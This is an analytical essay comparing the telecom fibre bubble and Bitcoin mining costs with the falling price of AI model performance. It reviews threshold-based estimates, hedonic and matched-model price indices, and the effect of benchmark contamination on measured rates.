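Investors relied on the common claim that internet traffic doubled every three or four months. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* refuted the claim with simple arithmetic. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or nearly 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Even with a generous count of 500 million internet users worldwide, each would then have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

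Traffic did grow at the claimed pace for a short time in 1995 and 1996, before returning to doubling each year. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a network engineers' mailing list, traced the later version of the claim back through a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998, which said that traffic doubled every 100 days and cited the network company UUNET. Three days later, Odlyzko explained on the same list that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, which others had mistaken for the traffic on all networks.

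Some builders expected new capacity to create its own demand. The Swiss academic network, SWITCH, provides a small test of this. Its link to the United States was badly congested in late 1998, when its managers tripled the capacity. Traffic rose sharply for a short time and then returned to its usual growth, which averaged 88 percent a year over almost five years.

Prices fell very fast once carriers began to fight for customers. A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures from the research firm TeleGeography that Gerena cites. The price fell 3.05-fold (67 percent) each year, compared with a long-run average of 1.58-fold (37 percent) for internet transit. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that the price of a 10-year contract for a smaller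 line had fallen from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million.

*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) attributes the crash to investors realising how far capacity exceeded traffic. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, had traded above $60 a share in 1999. It was worth less than a dollar a share when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, after an accounting fraud had come to light. Global Crossing, a builder of undersea cables once worth more than $40 billion, had filed that January and left its shareholders with nothing. The most often quoted estimate of the total fall in the value of telecom shares is about $2 trillion.

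Global Crossing had not believed the myth about traffic growth. Its business plan assumed that traffic would double each year, which was about right. But it wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special cable, ships and permits, and the myth attracted plenty of rivals who managed to get them. Customers hardly noticed the crash. Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecom services was still rising and that the collapse was on the supplier side.

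Prices fell partly because of technological progress, as better optical equipment lowered the cost of adding capacity. They also fell because the owner of a cable already in the ground will accept any price that covers the small expense of running it, even if that price never recovers the cost of laying it. Gerena describes carriers whose revenue did not cover operating costs and debt. Bankruptcy then let new owners buy networks for as little as one cent on the dollar, according to an analyst he interviewed, and those owners could charge low prices and still make a profit. Their unit costs were lower because earlier investors had already taken the loss on construction. Transit prices stayed low after the crash, but this is only weak evidence that the low prices reflected better technology.

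### Bitcoin mining and the wrong unit

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers called miners compete to add each new batch of payments, or block, to a shared ledger by making huge numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Each guess takes one calculation, a hash, and the miner who solves the puzzle receives newly created coins and the fees on the payments.

The first machines designed for Bitcoin mining, in 2013, used around 9,000 joules of energy per trillion hashes. Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP, released in 2024, uses 13.5. Energy per hash therefore fell about 44 percent a year (1.8-fold) for eleven years, faster than the price of solar modules, batteries or internet transit. Yet the network adds a block about every ten minutes and handles only a few payments a second, much as it did in 2013.

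The reason is that Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle roughly every two weeks to hold that pace. When machines become twice as efficient, miners can afford to make twice as many guesses, the puzzle becomes twice as hard, and the electricity bill ends up where it started. Suppose the reward for a block is worth R dollars, a hash takes energy e, energy costs p, and miners make H hashes per block. New miners join for as long as there is a profit to be had so, leaving aside the cost of the machines,

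H · e · p ≈ R

Halving e doubles H, so the cost of a block stays at R. If the block holds n payments, each payment costs R/n, regardless of the energy per hash. At $100,000 a coin, the current reward of 3.125 coins is worth $312,500, so each payment in a block of 3,000 uses about $100 of resources. Users pay only a small part of this in fees. Everyone who holds the currency bears the rest, because the new coins dilute their share.

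R also depends on the price of bitcoin, so here a mania in the asset raises the unit cost of the service. Users paid part of this increase directly in December 2017, when bitcoin was approaching $20,000 and people bidding against each other for space in the next block drove the average fee above $50.

Bitcoin's hashes provide security because anyone who wants to rewrite the ledger must out-calculate the honest miners. The deterrent is the money this would take. Since an attacker can buy the same efficient machines as the miners, doubling the number of hashes while halving the cost of each does not make an attack more expensive.

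Bitcoin therefore belongs in the top row of the table if the unit is a hash and in the bottom row if it is a payment. Chip designers made real progress in computing hashes, but no user wants a hash for its own sake. Fibre had a milder form of the same problem, because the cost per unit of capacity fell much faster than the cost per unit of traffic carried. A benchmark score may also be a doubtful unit for AI.

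### What students of bubbles look for

Economists and historians have proposed several ways to recognise or explain a bubble, and unit cost plays little part in most of them. *The Bubble Triangle* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) compares a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat. A bubble needs marketability (how easily people can buy and sell the asset), money and credit, and speculation, and either a new technology or a government policy provides the spark. LSE's *Book Review* (2021) notes that the comparison also allows for useful bubbles, since fires can renew some ecosystems. In this framework, a cheaper service could well help start a bubble, but it would not end one.

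Quinn and Turner tested the framework on 12 historical cases. According to the CFA Institute, they looked for prices that had doubled and then halved within three years, with a substantial effect on the wider economy. That is a sensible way to study how bubbles work, but because every case ends in a crash, the sample cannot show how often a boom backed by falling costs ends well, as the railway boom of the 1830s did.

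*Bubbles and Crashes* (Goldfarb and Kirsch, 2019) avoided this problem by starting from major innovations, only some of which led to bubbles. Bubbles were more likely when it was uncertain how the technology would make money, when novices were investing, when they could buy shares in companies devoted to the technology, and when the technology made a good story. Unit cost is not one of the four factors. A steep fall in cost might settle doubts about whether a technology works, but it doesn't show which companies will profit, and it makes the story better.

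Perez (2002), in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, comes closest to using unit cost. She argues that each technological revolution depends on a key input that has become cheap and keeps getting cheaper, such as oil in the age of the car and microchips in the age of computing. She uses this cheapness to identify a revolution, but not to reassure its investors. In her account, a financial frenzy and a crash typically come partway through, before the most widespread benefits.

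In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, Janeway (2012) judges a bubble by what speculators buy and who lends to them. A bubble does more good if it pays for new productive assets, and less harm if the losses fall on shareholders instead of banks. By this standard the fibre boom, though it ruined its shareholders, was much better than the housing boom, which relied on mortgage lending and brought down banks when it ended.

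### What a falling cost rules out

Tulips, houses and digital collectibles would have failed a test based on unit cost, because the underlying service did not become much cheaper to supply during the boom. Railways and fibre would have passed, and people went on using both for decades. A large and lasting fall in the unit cost of something customers want is therefore good evidence that a boom is not purely speculative. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the test would give the wrong result, and Bitcoin shows that the result depends on the choice of unit.

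The test offers investors much less protection. If the price falls by a factor of f each year and the quantity sold grows by a factor of g, annual revenue changes by a factor of g/f. Internet traffic was doubling each year, so g was about 2. With transit prices falling at their long-run rate of 1.58-fold a year, revenue would have grown about 27 percent a year. At the 3.05-fold rate seen between Los Angeles and New York, it would have shrunk by about a third each year. Anyone who believed traffic was growing 16-fold a year would have expected revenue to rise about fivefold annually, even with prices falling as fast as they did in the crash.

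## How fast has the price of a fixed level of AI performance fallen?

The lowest price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly 10-fold (90 percent) a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a fall of 5- to 10-fold (80 to 90 percent) a year, and Roodman estimates 13-fold (92 percent). Even a 5-fold annual fall is much faster than that of internet transit, whose price fell 1.58-fold (37 percent) a year. But these figures are averages, and the rates range from under 2-fold a year for some levels of performance to several hundred-fold for others. Part of that spread comes from how researchers measure the price.

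### The threshold method

Most of the estimates come from some version of the same procedure:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score on it, the threshold.
2. List the models that reach the threshold, with their release dates and prices.
3. Go through the list in order of date and keep a model only if it is cheaper than every earlier one.
4. Fit a time trend to the remaining prices, by finding the straight line that best fits their logarithms.

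If the natural logarithm of the price falls by m each year along that line, the annual factor is e^m.

In March 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, with a table of prices that anyone can use to repeat the calculation. One performance level they track is a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The first version of GPT-4 scored exactly 86 percent, and four later models each set a new low price for reaching that level.

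| Model | Release date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | $2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 |

The price fell 208-fold in 694 days (1.9 years). That is about 17-fold per year (208^(1/1.9) ≈ 17), or an annual decline of 94 percent. This calculation uses only the first and last prices. A regression line through all five prices gives just under 16-fold per year, also a 94 percent decline. The two estimates differ because the regression line need not pass through the first and last prices.

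With so few points, the estimated rate depends heavily on the end date. On 4 February 2025, the day before Gemini 2.0 Flash came out, the lowest price in the table was $2.19, which means the price had fallen by a factor of about 4.5 a year (78 percent) since March 2023. With an end date one day later, the annual factor is 17. Prices at fixed performance fall in steps, whenever a cheaper model passes the threshold, so a rate measured for one threshold over a year or two can be much too high or much too low.

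### Estimates from 2024 and 2025

Appenzeller based his November 2024 figure of 10-fold a year on two MMLU thresholds. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, could do it for $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall, or 10-fold a year (90 percent). For a score of 83, which no model reached before GPT-4, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or 12-fold a year (92 percent). He looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and averaged the prices of input and output tokens. He also warned that MMLU questions can easily end up in a model's training data, which would let a weak, cheap model reach a threshold.

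Cottier and colleagues applied the method to six benchmarks, with several performance thresholds on most of them, and found that the price of reaching a given threshold fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, or 89 to 99.9 percent. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science exam, fell by a factor of 40 a year, or 98 percent.

The estimate of a 900-fold annual fall is based on only four models over seven months. GPT-4o scored 53 percent on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens. By December, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, matched that score for $0.12, a 63-fold fall. Converting this to an annual rate assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Cottier and colleagues doubted that the fastest declines would persist, since all of them had happened within the previous year. The slower declines have longer records.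 The price of scoring 71 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, fell 27-fold over eighteen months, or about 9-fold a year.

A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a model needs and how often it is wrong. Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measured the cost of a correct answer instead. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, a buyer needs 1/R attempts on average, so a correct answer costs

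C / R

If a model costs 1 cent per attempt and is right a quarter of the time, each correct answer costs 4 cents on average. That makes it a better buy than a model that costs 5 cents and is always right, provided the buyer can tell which answers are correct. Comparing models this way, Gundlach and colleagues report that prices fell 24.5-fold a year (96 percent) on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold (69 percent) on the 2024 AIME, a harder school mathematics contest.

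The choice of regression can matter as much as the choice of test. The LessWrong forum post *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* (2025) uses WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and improves it after feedback. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 a task in mid-2023, and by 2025 an open-weight Llama model reached the same score for $0.0014. Ordinary regression, which treats the dates as exact and the costs as noisy, gives a halving time of 2.37 months, or a 33-fold price drop each year (97 percent). Treating the costs as exact and the dates as noisy gives 1.67 months, or about 146-fold a year (99.3 percent). The post's headline figure of two months, or about 65-fold a year (98 percent), is a compromise between the two. On a second coding benchmark with a shorter record, the same two regressions give drops of 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold a year.

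### One regression for every score

Gundlach and colleagues published their first estimates in November 2025 and revised them in March 2026. For each model, they took the lowest price per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. Their three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software.

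For their main estimate they did not choose thresholds. They fitted one equation to models of every score:

log P = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Y) + β₂ · t + ε

P is the cost of running the benchmark, Y is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, t is time in years and ε is the error. The logit of Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 95 to 97 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 52. The β₁ term accounts for the higher price of better models, so β₂ measures how prices change over time at the same score. Prices at a given score fall by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

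They also dropped every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, reasoning that a sensible buyer would not use it. For the remaining models, prices on GPQA Diamond and the AIME fell 5- to 10-fold a year (80 to 90 percent). With the dropped models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of 2.

GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 prices for 19 models, and although the average looks similar, the range of error is far wider. In an earlier conference abstract, Gundlach and colleagues reported a considerable price fall for GPQA Diamond but called the software result uncertain. This gap in the evidence matters because writing and repairing software is one of the main things customers pay these models to do.

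They give three reasons why their rates are lower than most of those from Cottier and colleagues. Newer models use more tokens, particularly reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and the price per token doesn't reflect this. Their price data start in April 2024, so they leave out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single unusually cheap model is less likely to determine the result.

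Their average covers a wide range of rates. When they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest in each group, the price fell 31-fold a year (97 percent) in the top group but only 1.7-fold (41 percent) in the bottom one. The weakest models were getting cheaper about as fast as internet transit once did.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

In September 2026, Roodman and Luke Emberson released *The plunging price of thought*, which tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over about three years. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Roodman and Emberson priced whole answers, so a model that writes ten times as many tokens costs ten times as much at the same price per token.

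The average price fell 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to a fall of about 92 percent a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079), or roughly 13-fold. This is only a little above the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range, although it covers a longer period and different benchmarks. The agreement between the two estimates is the best reason to believe that the true rate, measured this way, is near 10-fold a year. The rates in the hundreds came from short records and from prices per token.

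Prices fell at different rates for different subjects. In their summary, Roodman and Lynette Bye report declines of 7- to 10-fold a year (86 to 90 percent) for puzzles from games and 16- to 19-fold (94 to 95 percent) for mathematics. The fall was not always smooth. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. An exponential curve describes that pattern poorly.

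How fast the price of a performance level falls depends more on the level's age than on the subject. When models first reach a level, its price falls 66 percent a quarter, or 75-fold a year (99 percent). Two years later, it is falling 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year (79 percent). This fits the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between their score groups, since the highest scores are also the newest. In Cottier and colleagues' table, the fall in the price of GPT-3's score on MMLU also slowed, from about 17-fold a year (94 percent) between November 2021 and December 2023 to about 3.5-fold a year (71 percent) over the next ten months.

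Price declines have slowed on average, but at some performance levels they have sped up. The price of scoring 86 on MMLU fell only about 4-fold a year (75 percent) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and most of its decline came in the nine months after that. An analyst can't assume a slowdown on any one benchmark.

Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can charge a premium while it alone offers a new level of performance, and that competition and better technology then bring the price down quickly. If so, part of the early drop is a shrinking margin, and the 13-fold average overstates the fall in unit cost. The later rate of 4.7-fold a year is the more cautious figure to compare with price declines for solar panels or batteries. Margins may still be shrinking then, but that alone could not sustain a price decline of 79 percent a year for long.

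The 13-fold average therefore depends on the mix of old and new levels in the sample. It is higher when more of the benchmarks are ones on which models have only recently begun to do well, rather than ones they mastered years ago. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post from a software consultancy, estimates a faster decline. It reports that the price of a fixed level of ability fell 97 percent in a year, to about a thirtieth of what it had been, and that the decline is accelerating. The estimate is based on costs per task measured by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm.

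### The example of o3

Roodman and Bye illustrate the fall with two OpenAI models. In their example, o3 came out on 31 January 2025 and scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. Tabarrok and TechSpot both repeated the example.

The example appears to give either the wrong date or the wrong name for the first model. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on 31 January 2025 and o3 in April. If the first model was o3-mini, the price fell at least 80-fold a year (99 percent). If it was o3, the same fall took about fifteen months, and the annual factor is closer to 200 (99.5 percent).

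Either way, the example is far from typical. Even if the price had kept falling by 66 percent a quarter, the average rate for a newly reached level, it would have fallen about 650-fold in eighteen months. The mistake doesn't affect the 13-fold estimate, which comes from many models and thresholds, but anyone who remembers only the example will remember a rate at least six times too high.

### Is AI getting cheaper faster than anything before it?

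Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper 4 times faster than DNA sequencing did, 6 times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity. "Times faster" could mean several things here. TechSpot gives the fall in battery prices as about 100-fold from 1991 to 2024, which is 1.15-fold a year (13 percent). Dividing the annual factors, 13 by 1.15, gives 11. Dividing the percentage falls, 92 by 13, gives 7. Only the logarithms give the published figure:

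ln 13 / ln 1.15 ≈ 18

So AI's price falls as far in one year as battery prices fell in 18. This is a sensible way to compare exponential declines because it doesn't depend on the unit of time. It also lets us calculate the other rates. If AI's price falls k times as fast as another technology's, that technology's price falls by a factor of 13^(1/k) a year. The periods in the table come from Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

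| Technology | Period | How many times faster AI's price falls | Implied annual factor | Percentage fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | 2021–2026 | – | 13 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 1.15 | 13% |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 1.05 | 5% |

The figure for computing passes a rough check. At 1.53-fold a year, computing would become about 200 billion times cheaper over 61 years, and TechSpot describes the fall as hundreds of billions of times. The table also shows that DNA sequencing got cheaper by 47 percent a year and AI, coincidentally, by 47 percent a quarter.

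Roodman and Bye compare the percentages directly when they discuss the slowdown, so they call a price decline of 32 percent a quarter half as fast as one of 66 percent. On the logarithmic scale used in the technology comparison, the older levels are getting cheaper 2.8 times more slowly than the new ones.

AI's lead is too large to be explained by errors in the data, but the comparison favors AI because it sets five years of AI against records that run from 21 to 81 years and include slow stretches as well as fast ones. A fairer test would compare AI with the fastest five years of each older technology. The AI record is also thin at the start, since detailed measurements begin in 2023 and the figures for the two years before that rely on what Roodman and Bye call "coarser evidence".

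The other difference is the unit. A battery series tracks what buyers pay for a kilowatt-hour of storage, and every kilowatt-hour does much the same job. The AI series tracks the price of the cheapest model that can pass a particular test, and that model may be worse than its predecessor at everything the test leaves out.

It is also hard to infer the cause of a price decline from its speed alone. The price war on the Los Angeles–New York link made bandwidth much cheaper within two years. On a logarithmic scale, AI prices have fallen 2.3 times faster. They have also been falling for longer, which is stronger evidence that something other than a price war is the cause.

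### Why following the cheapest model gives high rates

The price of GPT-4's MMLU score would have fallen 208-fold even if GPT-4's own price had never changed, because the method switches from GPT-4 to four other models in turn and counts the full price difference each time as a price cut. This correctly measures the savings of a buyer who makes every switch. A company that kept its product on GPT-4 would have saved nothing, and one that switched a year late would have paid several times the lowest price until then.

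Taking the lowest price also biases the trend downward. The series can't rise, since step 3 discards any model that costs more than an earlier one. And as more models go on sale, the lowest price is likely to fall even if the typical model is no better value than before. When Gundlach and colleagues put the excluded models back, the decline shrank by almost half, which gives some idea of the effect. They suggest that developers may have built those models for other purposes, such as quick responses or skills that the benchmark doesn't test, and don't conclude that progress was slower for them. Hedonic indices, which estimate the relation between price and quality across the whole market, show an even slower fall.

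The starting point also affects the measured rate of decline. Cottier and colleagues set each threshold at the score of a well-known model, usually one of the best at the time. Each price record therefore begins when the score had just been reached and only an expensive model could reach it. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest in this early period.

A cheap model can reach a performance threshold more easily when the test is narrow. A small model trained mainly on science and mathematics can match a much larger one on GPQA Diamond without matching its general knowledge. If the test questions leaked into its training data, the model may lack even the skill being tested. Zhu found that excluding benchmarks with signs of such contamination changed the measured rate considerably.

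The method also has a bias in the opposite direction, because it doesn't count performance above the threshold. When Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B became the cheapest model to reach GPT-3's MMLU score of 44, at $0.07 per million tokens, it scored 75. The method counted the roughly thousandfold drop in price but not the higher score.

On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest model fell sharply. But the median cost of a full-credit answer fell only 25 percent, from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, on questions that models had answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026. Within individual questions that cost rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. Nearly two thirds of the questions now cost about a cent each to answer reliably. A score of 95 percent costs about $8 for the full set of 150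 answers, and the last 3.5 percentage points cost another $20.

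## Why do price indices show a much slower fall?

A price index covers a whole market instead of only the cheapest product that passes a test. Quality-adjusted indices for AI mostly show prices falling 40 to 70 percent a year (1.7- to 3.4-fold), whereas Roodman estimates that the lowest price for reaching a fixed score fell 92 percent a year (13-fold). Zhu finds that without the quality adjustment, the posted prices of existing models fell only 7 percent a year (1.07-fold), more slowly than the price of solar panels.

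### Three models at the same price

Suppose a company launches models A, B and C in that order, a year apart, each at $10 per million tokens. It never changes a price or withdraws a model. On some scale of capability, A scores 1, B scores 2 and C scores 3.

A matched-model index tracks the price of each existing product from one period to the next. A new model has no earlier price, so it enters the comparison only in its second period, and the index never counts its higher quality. If three models are released in turn, each better than the last, and each always costs $10, the index doesn't move, although $10 buys a much better model at the end than at the start.

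A hedonic index uses regression to estimate how much more a better product costs, then removes the effect of quality from the price change. Suppose that across the wider market each extra point of capability doubles the price. If the index counts every model on sale equally, average capability rises by half a point a year, which by itself would raise the price 1.41-fold (√2). The average price stays at $10, so the index falls 29 percent a year. If the index instead weights models by use and all buyers move to the newest model, the index halves every year.

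| Year | Models on sale | Matched-model index | Hedonic index, equal weights | Hedonic index, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | A, B | 100 | 71 | 50 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The choice of index matters for official statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, for software in the consumer price index. Zhu cites a precedent in computer chips, where an official matched-model index understated the fall in quality-adjusted prices once chipmakers had largely stopped repricing existing chips.

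### How Zhu built his index

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of web pages. To measure quality, he combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 782 models. He used many benchmarks because none covers every model, and the older ones have become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

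His scale uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. For model m and benchmark k,

logit(s) = a · (θ − d) + ε

where s is the model's score as a fraction, θ is its capability, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and ε is the error. Ten benchmarks with scores for both older and newer models serve as anchors, which put the different generations of tests on one scale.

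He then related price to capability:

log p = α + β · θ + δₜ + ε

Here p is the posted price of a model in month t, and β is the premium for capability. The month effect δₜ is the general level of prices after allowing for capability, so its movement over time is the index. Zhu re-estimated the equation over successive 13-month windows because the premium for capability was shrinking. Within a window, each monthly change splits exactly into two terms:

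δₜ − δₜ₋₁ = (change in average log price) − β · (change in average capability)

These changes are in natural logarithms, so a fall of x a year is an annual factor of e^x.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price term was +0.07 a year in logs, so the average posted price rose slightly, and the quality term was −0.58. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or 40 percent (1.7-fold), and all of that decline came from better models. The matched-model index fell by only 0.07, or 7 percent.

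The 95 percent interval for the main estimate is a fall of 10 to 59 percent a year (1.1- to 2.4-fold). The result is also uncertain because capability is itself an estimate. For his main result, Zhu drew twenty plausible capability values for each model and averaged the results. This adds noise that weakens the measured link between capability and price, so it probably understates the decline. Taking each capability estimate at face value gives a fall of 59 percent a year (2.4-fold), and a standard correction that pulls the least certain estimates towards the average gives 53 percent (2.1-fold). Zhu chose the main method before running the analysis, but he does not know which of the three is correct.

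### A decline in steps

Half of the index's total fall happened in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, two small, cheap OpenAI models, entered in September. GPT-5 nano alone accounted for 43 percent of September's fall. Models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.2 percent in either month.

The index fell 56 percent between January and December 2025, then rose by about 5 percent over the first seven months of 2026, though the margin of error also includes a fall. This is weak evidence that progress has stalled, since two months out of eighteen produced half of the earlier decline. Because the decline was so uneven, the annual rate also depends on the dates chosen. Starting in February 2025 instead of January leaves out the first big drop and lowers the rate from 40 to 35 percent (1.5-fold).

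The choice of end date caused a larger problem. The first version of the paper used prices through August 2026 and reported a decline of 52 percent a year (2.1-fold). The August prices came from live web pages, whereas all earlier prices came from archives, and only nine listings appeared in both July and August. Among the 203 models Zhu could match across the two months, the median price change was zero. He concluded that the August drop reflected the change of source and ended the main series in July. He decided this after seeing the August result, which is normally a reason for suspicion, but the evidence for it is strong.

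### Six suspect benchmarks

Test questions can accidentally leak into a model's training data, because developers train models on huge collections of web text that include such questions. If this benchmark contamination inflates the scores of cheap new models, a quality-adjusted index will overstate the fall in price.

Zhu checked whether newer models did better or worse on each anchor benchmark than their overall capability would predict. The most direct test compares models released before and after a benchmark's publication, since the earlier models cannot have trained on it. But seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, which leaves few earlier models to compare. A less direct test, which compares models by year of release, covered nine anchors and flagged six: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the arithmetic test GSM8K, the school science test ARC, and two tests of common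 sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Models from different years also differ in other ways, so a flag suggests possible contamination but doesn't prove it.

He then rebuilt the capability scale without the six. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the measured decline was smaller under all three treatments of error.

| How the index treats error in capability | Annual fall, all ten anchors | Annual fall, without the six |
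|---|---|---|
| Twenty plausible values (main method) | 40% (1.7-fold) | 29% (1.4-fold) |
| Standard correction | 53% (2.1-fold) | 30% (1.4-fold) |
| Estimates at face value | 59% (2.4-fold) | 32% (1.5-fold) |

In logs, these six results range from 0.34 to 0.89. The estimates from the main method are too imprecise to establish whether the six benchmarks make a difference, but the other two methods show a clear difference.

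The measured rate of price decline can change while the ranking of models stays the same, because the index depends on the distances between their capability scores. Suppose a weak model cost $1 last year and a strong one cost $8, and a new model that beats both now costs $1. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, each point multiplied last year's price by 8. The new model would have cost $64 last year, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen 64-fold. Now suppose the $8 model scores 1.5 instead of 1 on a different set of tests. The ranking and the gain from the weakest model to the newest are unchanged, but an eightfold rise in price now corresponds to 1.5 points. The new model would have cost $16 last year, so the fall is only 16-fold.

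The result was similar when Zhu removed the six benchmarks. With capability estimates taken at face value, the average gain in capability stayed at about 1.5 standard deviations, but the price premium for each standard deviation halved.

The lower rates may be wrong, since the six benchmarks may be sound and the other four may be contaminated in ways the test could not detect. Still, the audit shows that a quality-adjusted rate can depend heavily on a few old tests. Two of them, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, also supplied many of the rates in the threshold studies. If cheap new models have inflated scores on those tests, the threshold rates are too high as well, though nobody has measured by how much.

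### Other indices

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a faster decline by weighting models by use. Its data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer and publishes the number of tokens each processes. From February 2024 to October 2026, the paper's hedonic index fell 71 percent a year (3.4-fold). The regression controlled for a model's capability, its speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether it is open-weight.

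The matched-model index fell 14 percent a year (1.16-fold) with equal weights, but rose about 11 percent a year when weighted by use. Two price increases account for most of that rise. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly tripled in price in July 2025, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash nearly quadrupled in price in August 2026, both after low launch prices had attracted users. The average price paid per token, not adjusted for quality, fell 17 percent a year (1.2-fold).

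Zhang and colleagues agree with Zhu that nearly all of the price decline comes from new models and that existing models seldom get much cheaper. Both studies use prices collected by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes its own index. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* that quality-adjusted prices had fallen by an average of 80 percent in two years. Zhu dates this fall to the 22 months from March 2023 to January 2025, or about 58 percent a year (2.4-fold). A later OECD policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports a fall of nearly 80 percent for text models between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51 percent a year (2.0-fold). The earlier figure also covered images and audio, so the two figures do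 not establish that the fall has slowed.

The OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on the database behind the index, defines a model's price as the average across all the cloud companies that offer it, so one cheap host has a limited effect. The note also describes an adjustment for the hidden tokens that reasoning models produce and providers charge for. As written, the formula multiplies the output price by the visible share of the tokens, which would make these models look cheaper. The adjustment is presumably meant to do the opposite, so this may only be an error in the description.

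In *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach and divide the launch prices of frontier models by a capability score from Epoch AI. They argue that hedonic methods need a stable set of product characteristics, which AI lacks because it often improves in jumps. Using 21 launches between March 2023 and March 2026, two of which they left out of the trend, they found that the price per token fell 24.5 percent a year (1.3-fold) and the capability-adjusted price fell 38.5 percent a year (1.6-fold, with an interval of 14 to 56 percent). Haskel (2026), one of the four co-authors, compares the decline with that of computer hardware prices in the 1990s and 2000s.

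Dividing by a score makes the result depend on where zero falls on the scale. On Epoch AI's scale, a rise from 130 to 150 counts as 15 percent more capability. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same improvement would count as 67 percent. A hedonic regression avoids this problem because adding a constant to every model's capability leaves the month effects unchanged. The similarity between 38.5 percent and Zhu's 40 percent is therefore partly luck.

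### Why the rates differ

Weighting probably explains much of the gap between the indices. An index with equal weights counts a model that hardly anyone uses as much as the most popular one, and old models can stay on price lists long after their customers have left. Zhu tested this on 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025. Their quality-adjusted price fell 86 percent a year (7.0-fold, or 1.94 in logs) with equal weights and 95 percent a year (22-fold, or 3.07 in logs) when he weighted them by tokens.

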